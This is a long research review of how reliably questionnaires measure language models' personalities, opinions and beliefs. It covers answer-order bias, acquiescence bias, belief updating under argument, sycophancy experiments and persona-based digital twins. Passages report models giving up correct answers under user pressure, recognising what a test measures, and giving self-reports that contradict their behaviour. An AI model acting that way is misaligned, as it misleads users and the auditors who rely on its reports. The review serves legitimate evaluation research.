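Akshat Gupta, Xiaoyang Song and Gopala Anumanchipalli ran one of the early reliability checks in *Self-Assessment Tests are Unreliable Measures of LLM Personality* (2023). They asked the same personality questions using three prompts with the same meaning, and the same model got significantly different trait scores. They also tested reversing the order of the answer options, which makes no difference to people's results. *Personality testing of Large Language Models* (2023) tested models on two occasions and found that their scores had limited stability over time.

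A group led by Tommaso Tosato has studied how the order of the questions and the conversation around them affect a model's answers. *LLMs and Personalities* reports that shuffling the questions changed the answers substantially. Larger models were more consistent for most personas, but keeping the earlier questions and answers in the conversation made responses more variable, which the researchers had not expected. *Persistent Instability in LLM's Personality Measurements* (Tosato, Helbling and colleagues, 2025) extended the work to 25 open models, with between 1 billion and 685 billion parameters, and more than two million responses. The instability persisted, both with questionnaires written for people and with versions adapted to language models.

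The effect of conversation history is less clear than that of question order. Sandhan, Cheng and colleagues found in *CAPE* that history made the answers of seven models more consistent. Tosato, Lemay and colleagues (2024) found in *Personality at Scale* that history generally made answers more variable, but had the opposite effect in large models that received one question at a time. The way researchers present the questions may therefore explain why the results differ. Sandhan and colleagues attribute the added consistency partly to in-context learning, meaning that the model picks up a pattern from the text in front of it, which it can do without having a stable trait.

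Opinion polls have a similar problem with the order of the answers. Dominguez-Olmedo, Hardt and Mendler-Dünner (2023), in *Questioning the Survey Responses of Large Language Models*, gave 43 models 25 questions from the American Community Survey, a large government survey that asks about things like sex, income and health insurance. They repeated each question with the answers in different orders and measured how much a model favours whichever answer carries the letter A:

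A-bias = P(model picks A, averaged over orders) − 1/k

where k is the number of answers. Suppose a model picks A 80% of the time when researchers ask whether it has health insurance. If "yes" comes first, the model seems to represent a population in which 80% have insurance. If "no" comes first, the figure is 20%. The average over both orders is 50%, and the A-bias is 0.3.

All the models had a substantial A-bias. Once the researchers averaged over the orders, models without instruction tuning split their answers almost evenly on every question, even those that nearly all Americans answer the same way. Instruction-tuned models varied more from question to question, but this didn't generally bring them closer to the census. GPT-4 came closest, but its answers were still nearer to an even split than to the census on 19 of the 25 questions.

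An even split could be a reasonable answer from GPT-4 to questions about its sex or health insurance, since it has neither. But Dominguez-Olmedo and colleagues found a related pattern in opinion polls from OpinionQA and GlobalOpinionQA, where models seemed most aligned with whichever groups were closest to an even split. This could explain why models were found to represent people over 65 and widowed people poorly, since their answers are the furthest from even of any age or marital-status group. The researchers suspect that the apparent shift towards liberal and educated groups after training on human feedback could also be an artifact of answer order. However, there is other evidence for that shift, because IssueBench found a similar lean in texts without lettered options.

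Scores for cultural values have similar problems. In *Randomness, Not Representation*, Khan, Casper and Hadfield-Menell (2025) tested whether a model's closeness to a culture depends on the model or on the evaluation design, whether closeness on a few issues predicts closeness on others, and whether prompts can reliably make a model represent a given culture. They conclude that current survey methods have significant limitations and need systematic robustness checks. A map that places models near particular countries may therefore partly reflect how its makers set up the questions.

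Some kinds of rewording now affect models' answers less. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models established tests of sexism, racism and morality, and counted how many answers stayed the same when the prompt changed. When they rephrased the items, most models were about as consistent as a sample of 150 Americans. Replacing a colon with a question mark at the end of the prompt left at least three quarters of the answers unchanged in most models. But reversing the answer scale still changed many answers. Llama 3.1 8B kept only 28% of its answers on the racism test, and Qwen 2.5 7B kept only 19% on the sexism test.

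### A habit of agreeing

A model's profile can also be unstable because the model consistently agrees with statements regardless of their content. Suppose that, on a five-point scale, it gives "I am talkative" an average rating of 3.9 and "I am quiet" an average rating of 3.7. The second statement is reverse-keyed, so it counts as 6 − 3.7 = 2.3 towards extraversion. The trait score is the average of 3.9 and 2.3, which is 3.1, so the model appears to be neither extraverted nor introverted. But a person in the middle of the scale would rate both statements at about 3, whereas the model agrees with both even though they contradict each other. The trait score alone doesn't show this difference.

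Meyer, Garcia and Wulff (2026), in *Apparent Psychological Profiles of Large Language Models are Largely a Measurement Artifact*, separate the two tendencies with a simple model. Apart from noise, the average ratings on a five-point scale are

forward-keyed rating = trait + bias

reverse-keyed rating = (6 − trait) + bias

A positive bias means a habit of agreeing, and a negative one a habit of disagreeing. Solving for both gives

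trait = 3 + (forward − reverse)/2

bias = (forward + reverse)/2 − 3

The model in the example has a trait of 3.1 and a bias of +0.8. It would score 3.9 for extraversion on a questionnaire with only forward-keyed items and 2.3 on one with only reverse-keyed items, so the choice of items can make the same model look sociable or withdrawn.

The equations also suggest a test for a whole group of respondents, using the correlation ρ between their ratings of "I am talkative" and "I am quiet". The correlation will be negative if respondents differ mainly in the trait, because those who agree more with one statement will agree less with the other. It will be positive if they differ mainly in bias, which moves both ratings in the same direction. Bias accounts for a share (1 + ρ)/2 of the systematic differences between respondents.

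Meyer and colleagues applied this to answers to the 300-item inventory from 56 instruction-tuned models and an archive of 20,993 people. The models were given no persona and saw each item in a new conversation. For neuroticism, ρ was −0.82 in people and +0.68 in models, so bias accounts for 9% of the differences between people and 84% of those between models. Across all five traits, its share was 9–16% for people and 81–90% for models. Five models gave every item the same number, but ρ stayed positive for every trait when they were excluded.

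Some models tend to disagree, so a general tendency to please can't explain the bias. The bias is also quite stable within a model, at least on similar questionnaires. In a sense the scores do describe something stable, but it is only the model's style of answering questionnaires.

The bias was smaller in more capable models. The researchers' index of bias covers 14 scales and tasks on personality and risk. Open models averaged 0.48 on it, ten proprietary models, including GPT-5.4 and Claude Opus, averaged 0.23, and human respondents averaged 0.09. But size alone made little difference among open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

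Such a bias also inflates alpha when every item has the same direction, because it moves all the ratings together. Meyer and colleagues compared 29 scales and tasks and found that the larger the share of reverse-keyed items, the less the models' answers agreed with one another (a correlation of −0.95, compared with −0.41 in people). Alpha was between 0.85 and 0.96 on instruments with few or no reverse-keyed items, while the average correlation between items fell to about zero on balanced instruments. The Amazon survey has no reverse-keyed items, so its high alphas could reflect either a consistent attitude or a consistent habit of answering.

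Meyer and colleagues also want earlier reliability results re-examined, including those of Serapio-García and colleagues. The Serapio-García results should hold up better, because 40% to 60% of the items for each trait in the 300-item inventory are reverse-keyed. A habit of agreeing would lower alpha on such a questionnaire, so values above 0.90 are hard to explain unless the simulated respondents really differed in the trait. Both findings can be true. The characters a model plays differ in extraversion because their descriptions do, whereas models answering as themselves differ mostly in how they use the scale.

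The bias shares describe only differences between models. If training had made every model equally agreeable, agreeableness would be real but would explain none of these differences. Meyer and colleagues found most models near the middle of each trait scale, which counts against this possibility. However, Song and colleagues found that questionnaires consistently gave eight open models higher scores for traits and values such as agreeableness and benevolence than for neuroticism and power. Models may therefore share a profile in their questionnaire answers, so it matters whether that profile extends to their behaviour.

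Response bias may also help explain an earlier result from factor analysis, which finds groups of items whose ratings rise and fall together. In human data, these groups correspond to the Big Five. Tom Sühr, Florian Dorner and colleagues applied the method to models in *Challenging the Validity of Personality Tests for Large Language Models* (2023). Jung and colleagues report that in this study and another like it, the groups were arbitrary and didn't match the human ones. If models tend to agree with both "I am talkative" and "I am quiet", the two items will end up on the same side of a factor, while in people they lie at opposite ends.

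### Scores and behaviour

Even a repeatable score is little help in predicting what a model does if the two are unrelated. Jung and colleagues therefore compared each test with a task that users might give a chatbot. For sexism, the models wrote reference letters for men and women, and the researchers counted stereotypically gendered words. For racism, the models recommended neighbourhoods to white and Black users who were moving to a large American city. For morality, the models gave advice on everyday dilemmas.

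The models' test scores correlated with each other much as people's do. Models with higher sexism scores also tended to have higher racism scores, with a rank correlation of 0.47. But the correlations between test scores and behaviour were weakly positive at best, and for sexism and racism they were negative. Gemini 2.5 Flash had a low sexism score, yet its letters for women praised their warmth and generosity in stereotypical terms. In the housing task, the larger models in a family tended to treat Black and white users more differently than the smaller ones did, despite getting lower racism scores.

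The negative correlation on the reference-letter task makes a low sexism score poor evidence that a model is safe to use for writing such letters. It doesn't prove that low scorers are generally more sexist, because a word count in reference letters captures just one form of sexism, and with only 16 models completing the tasks, the correlations are imprecise. Jung and colleagues suggest that a blunt statement such as "Women are too easily offended" may trigger a model's safety training, while a request for a letter does not.

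Song and colleagues found that questionnaires and a model's likely replies gave different results for both values and the Big Five personality traits. Two personality questionnaires ranked a model's traits similarly (an average rank correlation of 0.77), but their rankings had correlations of only 0.26 and 0.11 with the ranking from its replies. People whose questionnaires pointed to a certain trait did identify more with the replies linked to it, so the replies themselves don't explain the difference.

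The researchers suspected that models recognise what a questionnaire is measuring. They showed seven models an item and the definition of a trait or value, and asked whether the item measured that trait or value. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the models scored between 0.69 and 0.83 on average for questionnaire items, but only 0.09 for the replies to users. Song and colleagues then rewrote the items to make them less obvious. For example, they replaced "is talkative" with a description of someone who keeps conversations going after others have run out of things to say.

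The answers were less consistent on the rewritten items. With the original personality items, the trait an item belonged to explained 49% of the variation in a model's ratings. With the rewritten ones it explained 24%, where random grouping would give about 9%. The drop for values was smaller, from 53% to 43%, and not statistically significant (p = 0.078). Instruction tuning raised the figure for the original value items from 42% to 61% but made no difference to the rewritten ones. Instruction-tuned models may therefore score better partly because they are better at recognizing what the test is about. This doesn't explain all of the consistency, since answers to the rewritten personality items were still more consistent than chance.

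*The Personality Illusion* (2025), by Pengrui Han, Rafal Kocielnik and colleagues, had found the same gap with behavioural tasks. The models answered personality questionnaires coherently, but the resulting profiles did not predict their choices in the tasks.

### When self-reports do predict behaviour

In June 2026, several of the same researchers published a partial reply to their own result, *Rethinking Psychometric Evaluation of LLMs* (Kocielnik, Han and colleagues, 2026). They point out that broad traits don't predict particular actions well in people either, with correlations rarely above 0.20. A person's stated intention to do a specific thing in a specific situation predicts that action much better, with a correlation of about 0.47. The researchers therefore replaced general questions, such as whether the model is cautious, with questions about the task, such as whether it intends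 to turn over cards carefully in this game.

Kocielnik and colleagues tested 11 models on four tasks, which measured risk-taking in a card game, giving in to other people's opinions (sycophancy), how well the model's stated confidence holds up (honesty), and implicit bias in associations between words. Each model did each task 54 times, under different sampling settings and instructions, and they correlated its self-reports with its behaviour across these runs. They asked whether a model does more of something in the runs where it reports a stronger inclination to do it, whereas Jung and colleagues asked whether the models with the highest scores behave worst.

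When the questions and the task were part of the same conversation, the correlation averaged 0.40 across risk-taking, sycophancy and honesty, which is about as high as in people. Big Five scores did not predict behaviour under the same conditions. Only 3 of 88 correlations were statistically significant, fewer than the four or so expected by chance, and two of the three went in the wrong direction.

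But a model may act on its answers only because they are still in its context. To test this, Kocielnik and colleagues moved the questions and the task into separate conversations. They also checked whether the behaviour was the same with and without the questions in the context.

| Task | Self-report and behaviour, same conversation | Self-report and behaviour, separate conversations | Behaviour with and without the questions in view |
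|---|---|---|---|
| Honesty | 0.67 | 0.53 | 0.45 |
| Sycophancy | 0.47 | −0.07 | −0.02 |
| Risk-taking | 0.22 | 0.12 | 0.41 |
| Implicit bias | −0.59 | −0.66 | 0.98 |

For sycophancy, the questions had been shaping the behaviour. In a separate conversation, the models still reported similar intentions, but their behaviour was unrelated to their earlier behaviour. Honesty was more consistent. The questions had almost no effect on implicit bias, but the self-reports about it were reliably wrong. The stronger a model's stated intention to avoid bias, the more stereotyped its associations were. Kocielnik and colleagues count this as a success for their theory, because people who try hard to suppress a bias can show the same reversal, but the self-reports would still mislead an auditor who trusted them.

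The averages also hide large differences between models. Only Claude 4.5 Haiku (0.65) and Llama 3.3 70B (0.66) kept a clearly positive correlation between self-reports and behaviour across separate conversations. Qwen 235B's correlation fell from 0.72 to −0.14. Giving the models a persona made their self-reports more consistent but didn't restore the correlation in any model that had lost it. Similarly, *Stable Personas* (2026) found that characters' self-ratings hardly changed over long conversations, while observers' ratings of characters with a strong trait fell by 2.7 to 4.0 points.

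The evidence therefore supports using questionnaires to measure personality mainly when the model is playing a character. If a prompt describes someone as very extraverted, a capable model will answer and write accordingly, and a balanced inventory can detect the difference. The answer to a specific question can also predict what a model will do next in the same conversation. The evidence does not support giving a model a Big Five questionnaire without a persona and treating the result as its personality.

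Models may still have dispositions. The implicit-bias results were nearly identical across conversations, and the models in IssueBench had clear default stances on most issues. Both findings come from observing what models do across many prompts. Meyer and colleagues leave open whether models lack stable traits or whether human questionnaires, with items about things like enjoying parties, are the wrong way to look for them.

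Studies of belief change are less affected by response bias than studies of traits, because they subtract one answer from another. If a model with a bias of +0.8 rates a claim at 3.9 before an argument and 4.4 after it, the bias is in both ratings and cancels out, leaving a change of +0.5. This works only if adding the argument to the conversation doesn't change the bias. Conversation history and question order can change a model's answers considerably, so experiments on models need a control condition, just as experiments on people do.

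## How do a model's own stated beliefs move under evidence and argument?

Researchers test whether an argument changes a model's belief by asking it a question, adding the argument to the conversation, and asking again. Psychologists use the same design with people, but researchers can restart a model and repeat the question without the argument or with a different speaker. "Belief" here means an observable answer or choice, and most of these researchers make no claim about any inner state behind it.

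### Words and actions

Geng, Chen and colleagues (2025) applied this design to six models in *Accumulating Context Changes the Beliefs of Language Models*. Each model first answered questions by choosing between two opposing statements. In separate tests it chose an action, sometimes by calling a software tool, and another model judged which stance the action implied. For example, a model that supports veganism should pick the vegan restaurant. Each model then completed a task that filled its context (the text it can draw on when answering) and repeated both kinds of test.

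In some tasks, another model tried to persuade the tested model. The two debated a moral dilemma or a potentially unsafe request, or the other model spent ten rounds using a set technique, such as presenting facts or appealing to empathy. In other tasks, with nobody trying to persuade it, the tested model read political texts of up to 80,000 words or researched the same subjects online, then answered 51 survey questions on issues such as gun control. The table shows the percentage of answers and actions that changed.

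| Model | Debate: answers | Debate: actions | Reading: answers | Reading: actions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 54.7 | 40.6 | 13.5 | 10.1 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 24.9 | 40.0 | 18.4 | 17.8 |
| DeepSeek V3.1 | 44.4 | 23.9 | 12.2 | 9.1 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 24.4 | 17.8 | 6.7 | 15.6 |
| Grok 4 | – | – | 27.2 | 23.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | – | – | 13.0 | 25.6 |

GPT-5 changed most when the other model presented facts, which shifted 72.7% of its answers and 43.3% of its actions. The debate and reading columns cover different questions, so comparing them is not enough to show that debate is the stronger influence.

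Answers and actions often changed at different rates. After debates, GPT-5 changed its answers more than its actions, while Claude 4 Sonnet did the reverse. When Geng and colleagues varied conversation length for these two models, most of the change in answers came early, but the actions kept changing as the conversation went on. Even equal rates wouldn't show that answers and actions agree, because a model might change its answer on some questions and its action on others.

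These percentages also count every change, whatever the cause. None of the tasks had the model read something irrelevant, so we don't know how many answers would have changed anyway, but the direction of the changes gives some idea. GPT-5 initially gave conservative answers to 21.6% of the political questions. That share rose by 7.2 points after conservative texts and fell by 1.4 points after progressive ones, an average shift of 4.3 points towards the text's politics. GPT-5 changed 13.5% of its answers in total, so about 9% must have moved towards the text's politics and 4.5% away from it. By the same calculation, about a third of Grok 4's changes were also away from the text's politics.

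Geng and colleagues then tested whether the relevant passages caused the changes in answers. They hid the sentences closest in meaning to each survey question and had the model read the rest. Grok 4 changed 90% of its answers after reading conservative texts, both in full and with the 200 most relevant sentences hidden. They conclude that a text's overall framing matters more than the specific information in it. However, reading only the 50 most relevant sentences also changed 90% of Grok 4's answers, so either part of the text seems to have been enough. Each of these rates comes from just three texts and ten questions.

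### A debate with a person

Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond One-Way Influence*, measured both the person and the model in the same conversation. They recruited 266 Americans and assigned each person one of 50 topics, such as whether schools should encourage parents to track their children by GPS. Two groups debated GPT-4o for at least ten minutes, and in one of them the model had a profile of the participant. A control group instead read a fixed statement against their view.

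On a five-point scale, people's ratings changed by an average of 0.87 points after a debate with the standard chatbot and by 0.75 points in the control group, an estimated effect of 0.12 points that was not statistically significant (p = 0.48). The model's rating moved by about 1.2 points, or 1.46 if it had the participant's profile. The average distance between person and model fell from 3.46 to 1.71 points. The model usually moved closer to neutral without switching sides.

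Jiang and colleagues' experiment is good evidence that GPT-4o doesn't hold an assigned stance under pressure, but weaker evidence that models are more persuadable than people. They instructed GPT-4o to oppose whatever the participant thought, so it was retreating from an assigned position, not a view of its own. They also fixed its starting stance in advance and measured only where it ended up. For the participants, they averaged the size of each change and ignored its direction, so a modest shift towards the chatbot could be lost among random changes. Velez and colleagues found that people can change their views in such conversations.

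### Is the update the right size?

A large shift in a model's stated belief is reasonable if the evidence is strong. To judge whether a model moved too far, researchers need a problem with a known correct update, such as coin flips.

Samanta, Magesh and colleagues (2026), in *BayesBench*, showed models 100 flips of a coin with an unknown bias, one per message. After each flip they gave the running totals and asked the model to predict the next flip by replying "A" or "B". They read the probability the model assigned to heads, and averaged over both ways of assigning the letters. The reference is Bayes' rule for someone who initially considers every bias equally likely:

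P(heads) = (heads so far + 1) / (flips so far + 2)

After 15 heads in 20 flips, for example, the correct answer is 16/22, or 0.73.

The seven models, from the Llama 3 and Qwen 2.5 families, had between 3 billion and 70 billion parameters. Their estimates usually moved in the right direction, but smaller models tended to stay too close to 0.5, and larger ones often went too far towards 0 or 1. The error also depended on how many flips each message contained. Qwen 3B's average error was 0.26 with one flip per message, 0.15 with ten, and 0.18 with all 100 in one message. The evidence was the same each time, and the prompt included the totals, so the model didn't need to count.

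The overshoot is harder to interpret than Samanta and colleagues suggest. Someone asked to predict the next flip of a coin that lands heads 75% of the time should always say "heads". A model that puts nearly all its probability on that answer may therefore be giving the best answer rather than revealing an overconfident belief about the coin.

The same problem affects a second task. Models saw one user's ratings of 50 films, with the titles hidden, and had to work out which of four types of viewer the user was and how the user would rate another film. Samanta and colleagues scored the answers by their total variation distance from the Bayesian answer, which is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions. It is 0 if they are identical and 1 if they don't overlap. From Llama 3B to Llama 70B, the distance fell from 0.61 to 0.45 for viewer type but rose from 0.28 to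 0.53 for the new rating. Samanta and colleagues conclude that larger models infer more about the user but don't reliably turn that information into calibrated predictions. Part of the increase could again come from models picking the single likeliest rating. The models also saw only each type's average rating per film, while the Bayesian reference used the full distributions.

Models still deviate from Bayes' rule when tested with other elicitation methods. *From Prompts to Posteriors* (2026) tested models from several families and release years and reports that they did not make accurate Bayesian updates when they answered without first writing out intermediate reasoning steps. A model's probabilities from separate conversations often contradicted one another.

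### How much evidence is behind an answer

Even a correct estimate doesn't show how firmly a model holds it. Ann and Ben, for example, agreed about their coin but updated differently. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the content of a belief as the current prediction, and its weight as the number of new observations that prediction counts for. For an ideal observer who has seen 64 flips, the weight is 64, whether the flips were listed one by one or summarized as "48 heads and 16 tails".

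To measure the weight, they gave a model old evidence with a share π of heads, added m new flips with a share κ of heads, and asked for an estimate. They repeated this with different shares and fitted

estimate = c + aπ + Sκ

where c is a constant, a is how strongly the old evidence still affects the estimate, and S is how strongly the new evidence does. The weight is then

w = m·a/S

With 64 old flips and 16 new ones, a Bayesian who starts with no preference has a = 64/82 = 0.78 and S = 16/82 = 0.195, so the old evidence counts as w = 16 × 0.78/0.195 = 64 flips. For a model with a = 0.6 and S = 0.4, it would count as only 24.

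Across nine open models with 8 billion to 397 billion parameters, 64 flips counted as much as 20 to 53 new ones when the model saw the list, and as much as 9 to 151 when it saw the summary. The largest models came no closer to 64 than the smallest. Li and colleagues also took cases where the list and the summary had led a model to nearly the same estimate, and added the same 16 flips to both. In four of the six models they ran themselves, the estimate then moved 1.6 to 2.2 times as far after the summary as after the list. In Qwen3.8-27B it moved 2.5 times as far after the list as after the summary, and in Qwen3-32B it moved about as far after either.

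The wording of the question also changed how much weight the model gave a source's claim. When a source simply told Llama 3.1 8B the coin's chance of heads, 16 new flips didn't change the model's answer when asked how many heads to expect in the next 100 tosses. When Li and colleagues asked an equivalent question, the probability that the next toss would be heads, the model revised its estimate and gave the source's claim as much weight as 54 flips.

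Reasoning largely fixed the problem. When allowed to reason, three of the Qwen models wrote down the old counts, added the new ones and answered from the total. They then gave the 64 flips a weight of 58 to 67, whether the flips were listed or summarized. A model that miscounted also answered from its wrong total. Among proprietary models, Gemini 4 Argon and Claude Opus 5.5 gave both forms a weight near 64, while GPT-6 Sol gave the summary only 0.55 to 0.73 times the weight of the list.

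Li and colleagues propose that a model works out the weight of its evidence again from the text in front of it each time it answers, rather than keeping a count. They tested this by changing some models' internal activations so that the models predicted heads as if they had seen a different list of coin flips. In two models with 8 billion parameters, 16 new flips removed at least three quarters of the artificial change, whereas beliefs based on a real list kept over 40% of their effect. A passage of the same length about a library left the artificial change in place. But Qwen3.8-27B kept the artificial change about as well as a real one, so the explanation may not hold for every type of model.

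*Probing the Lack of Stable Internal Beliefs in LLMs* reports a similar result from a guessing game in which a model secretly picked a target and answered yes-or-no questions about it. The target tended to drift from turn to turn unless it was written in the context. Anything a model needs to retain over a long conversation, including how sure it was, may therefore have to be written there too.

### Persuasion towards a false answer

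Communication researchers divide persuasion into source, message, channel and receiver. Huang, Kwak and An (2026), in *Vulnerability of LLMs' Stated Beliefs?*, used this scheme to organise an experiment on six models. They varied the source (a member of the model's own group or a supervisor), the message (politer wording or added statistics) and the receiver (a prompt giving the model low self-esteem or a level of confirmation bias). The channel was always a text conversation.

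The models answered 1,236 yes-or-no questions on general facts, medical research and hate speech. They then read up to four messages arguing for the wrong answer through repetition, logic, credibility or emotion. After each message, Huang and colleagues asked the question again, but left the repeated question and its answer out of the conversation so that earlier answers couldn't influence later ones. They define robustness as 100 minus the percentage of questions that the model first got right and then got wrong by the fourth message.

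Without any of the extra tactics, average robustness was 71.7% for GPT-4o-mini and 3.5% for Llama 3.2 3B, which usually changed its answer after the first message. Larger models were not always more robust. Qwen 2.5 scored 49.3% with 7 billion parameters and 32.5% with 72 billion. Answers to medical questions were the easiest to overturn. The scores are somewhat inflated for models that know less, because a question that the model got wrong from the start counts as robust.

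The tactics had no consistent effect across models. The low self-esteem prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini's robustness on general facts from 84.0% to 64.5%. Attributing the message to a supervisor made Mistral 7B harder to persuade on hate speech, raising its robustness from 45.5% to 75.4%. Asking models to state their confidence with each answer lowered average robustness in 12 of the 18 combinations of model and subject. Huang and colleagues had hoped it would strengthen resistance, as it can in people.

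They also trained the models on cases where persuasion had succeeded. In a separate comparison, this raised GPT-4o-mini's robustness from 60.1% to 98.6%, but Llama 3.3 70B's only from 13.1% to 13.7%. Just telling GPT-4o-mini to maintain correct answers raised its robustness to 95.0%. However, every message in this experiment argued for a false answer, so a model that never changed its answer would score 100%.

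### Sycophancy or warranted updating?

Sycophancy is excessive agreement with a user, such as giving up a correct answer merely because the user disagrees. A model that gives up a correct answer because the user has shown it a convincing source is updating as it should, even if the source later turns out to be wrong. An experiment that records only whether the answer changed can't distinguish the two. The opponents in Geng and colleagues' debates, and the people in Jiang and colleagues' study, supplied arguments and social pressure together.

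One way to separate them is to keep the claim the same and change who makes it. Atwell, Heydari and colleagues (2025), in *BASIL*, asked models how probable an outcome was, for example that a negotiation would end in a certain way or that people would find an action immoral. In one version of the prompt, nobody gave an opinion. In another, a named third person believed the outcome would occur, and in another the user did. The extra effect of the user is the change in log odds between the last two:

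user effect = log[p(user)/(1 − p(user))] − log[p(third person)/(1 − p(third person))]

The third person serves as a control, because anyone's opinion may be some evidence. For GPT-4o-mini, the third person's opinion raised the log odds by 0.323, and attributing the opinion to the user added another 0.075. Those shifts would move a probability of 50% to 58% and then to 60%, so most of the change did not depend on the opinion being the user's. In Llama 3.2 1B, the third person's opinion had almost no effect, but attributing it to the user added 1.163, enough to move a probability of 50% to 76%. The control isn't perfect, since users may know more about their own situation than a stranger does.

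Atwell and colleagues also tested whether the user's opinion makes a model less rational by its own standards. They asked each model for its prior and for how likely the evidence would be if the outcome did or didn't occur, then used Bayes' rule to calculate the answer those estimates imply. This method works for moral questions, which may have no agreed correct answer. A shift towards the user tended to increase the error when the model had updated too far and reduce it when the model had updated too little. That is close to true by definition, but it shows why a fall in error after the user gives an opinion isn't evidence of good reasoning.

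In BayesBench, models judged whether a Reddit poster was in the wrong, either from a neutral account of the facts or in conversation with a simulated poster. In conversation, they gave a lower probability that the poster was at fault, especially early on. Larger models reduced this bias as the facts came in. By the end, only the Qwen models with 14 billion and 32 billion parameters had a clearly higher average error, across guilty and innocent posters, in conversation than with the neutral account.

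Researchers can also vary the evidence separately from the pressure. *BeliefScope* (2026) argues for this because earlier sycophancy benchmarks usually kept the evidence fixed. *Sycophancy Suppression Can Impair Rational Updating* (2026) gives four small open models either a bare challenge, where the user suggests a wrong answer and asks if the model is sure, or a reference note with real evidence. Another condition presents the same note as the user's own opinion. The study reports how often the challenge turns a right answer into a wrong one, and how often the evidence turns a wrong answer into a right one. A model that rarely changes its answers does well on the first measure and badly on the second. As the title indicates, training a model to resist pressure can make it worse at accepting evidence.

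Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026), in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?*, found the same trade-off in newer models. They gave two versions of GPT-5.6, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Sonnet 5 multiple-choice questions, along with a claim that a particular wrong answer was correct. The models followed the claim more often when it came from an apparently credible source than when it came from the user, and they followed it more often as the source's stated accuracy rose. When the user and a more trustworthy source backed different wrong answers, models that changed their answer mostly chose the source's. The user still had some special influence, since models followed an unsupported claim from the user more often than one from a neutral third party.

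If models agreed with users in order to please them, they should agree less when the user can't see the answer. Shapira and colleagues told models that either the user or only a private grader would see it, and found little difference in how much the models agreed. They therefore regard this kind of sycophancy as ordinary updating that gives the user's word too much weight. Training on human approval could still have caused the problem, because a habit that training rewarded could persist even when the user can't see the answer. But evidence from inside open models also supports the researchers' view. When they disabled a tiny set of weights that supported sycophancy, the models also became less responsive to corrections from reliable sources.

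In another comparison, half the questions were ones that the model had initially got wrong, and the claim supported the right answer. Opus 5 adopted the user's answer 21% of the time and Sonnet 5 did so 78% of the time. When the claim came from a credible source, the rates were 27% for Opus 5 and 98% for Sonnet 5. Sonnet 5 gives in to users far too easily, but it distinguishes more between a credible source and a user's bare assertion, with a gap of 20 percentage points compared with 6 for Opus 5.

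## How closely does a persona make a model answer like a given person?

Predicting how an argument will change someone's mind requires knowing roughly what that person thinks beforehand. Researchers can ask the person and put the answer in the prompt, but much of the appeal of digital twins is that they should answer questions the person has never been asked, using other things the person has told researchers.

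### What goes into a persona

*Beyond Persona Prompting* (Milano and Marocco, 2026) traces the idea to *Out of One, Many* (2023), by the political scientist Lisa Argyle and colleagues. Argyle's group gave GPT-3 short backstories built from demographic facts, and its answers reproduced the overall response patterns of the corresponding groups of people, which they called algorithmic fidelity. Because this describes groups, a model can reproduce the split of opinion among older Republicans without being able to predict which of them hold the minority view.

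Later researchers have mostly tried to add detail.

| Persona | What the model receives | Size in the studies below |
|---|---|---|
| Demographics | Facts such as age, region, income and party | 14 facts |
| Trait scores | Test results, such as being in the 26th percentile for extraversion | About 13,000 characters, with demographics |
| Past answers | Survey questions with the person's answers | Over 500 questions, about 128,000 characters |
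| Interview | The transcript of a conversation | Two hours of talk |
| Trained latent variables | Numbers that feed into the model's internal layers, with no description in words | 5 numbers |

Five numbers contain less information than an interview, but researchers train the model to use the numbers, whereas they only put the other personas in the prompt.

Peng, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Digital Twins are Funhouse Mirrors*, published the prompt they used to give a model a person's past answers. It tells the model to answer new survey questions as if it were the person in the profile, stay consistent with that person's earlier answers, and allow for human uncertainty and bias. The profile is a long list of questions with their answer options and the person's choices. In the sample profile, a woman from the Midwest strongly disagrees that she is talkative, strongly agrees that she does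 a thorough job, and would buy a large bottle of laundry detergent for $5.98. The new questions follow the profile, with blanks for the answers.

### Early results

*Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024), by Joon Sung Park and colleagues, did the most to raise hopes for twins. They interviewed over 1,000 people for two hours each and used the transcripts as personas. The twins then answered questions from the General Social Survey. According to Toubia, Gui and colleagues (2025), in *Database Report*, the twins' accuracy in reproducing people's answers was 85% of the human ceiling, which is how accurately the people reproduced their own answers two weeks later.

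Peng and colleagues point out that Park's data are not public, so outsiders can't check how much the interviews overlapped with the survey. If someone mentioned in their interview that they go to church every Sunday, their twin could answer a survey question about church attendance just by looking it up in the interview.

Toubia and colleagues built a public alternative called Twin-2K-500. In early 2025, they surveyed 2,058 Americans in four waves that took each person about two and a half hours in total. The questions covered demographics, 19 personality tests, reasoning tests, economic games, classic experiments on biases in judgement, and whether the person would buy each of 40 products at a given price. The last wave repeated the experiments and the product questions, which gives a human ceiling for those items. Peng and colleagues report that the first twins built from these data were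 72% accurate, or 88% of the ceiling, which implies a ceiling of about 82%.

Neither relative accuracy shows how well a twin would have done without knowing anything about the person. That requires a comparison with weaker personas.

### Nineteen new studies

Peng and colleagues invited the people in Twin-2K-500 back for 19 new studies, run between April and June 2025. A total of 1,784 people took part, most of them in several studies, giving a combined sample of 13,506. The subjects included hiring algorithms, misinformation, privacy, luxury goods and political donations. The researchers preregistered the studies, 164 outcomes (such as how willing someone is to share a certain article) and the main measures of performance. Each twin was GPT-4.1 given the person's full set of past answers and then the same new questions.

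They measured accuracy by rescaling the mean absolute error:

accuracy = 1 − (average distance between twin and person) / (range of the scale)

If a person answers 5 on a scale from 1 to 7 and the twin answers 6, the accuracy is 1 − 1/6, or 0.83. For each outcome, the researchers also calculated the correlation across people between the twins' answers and the real ones. They compared the full twins with personas containing only the 14 demographic facts, with an empty persona that was the same for everyone, and with random answers.

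| Persona | Accuracy | Correlation |
|---|---|---|
| Full set of past answers | 0.748 | 0.197 |
| Demographics only | 0.746 | 0.145 |
| Empty | 0.734 | 0.080 |
| Random answers | 0.629 | 0.001 |

Giving the model several hundred of a person's answers improved accuracy by 0.014 over giving it no information about them, and by 0.002 over giving it only their demographics. The 0.002 gain was not statistically significant (p = 0.37). Correlation improved more, but was still low at 0.197. If answers were normally distributed, twins with this correlation would correctly identify which of two random people gave the higher answer 56% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing.

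Even an empty persona has a correlation above zero, because some participants saw different versions of a question and the model's answers depend on the version. Some of the full twins' correlation of 0.197 presumably has the same source, rather than coming from knowledge of individuals.

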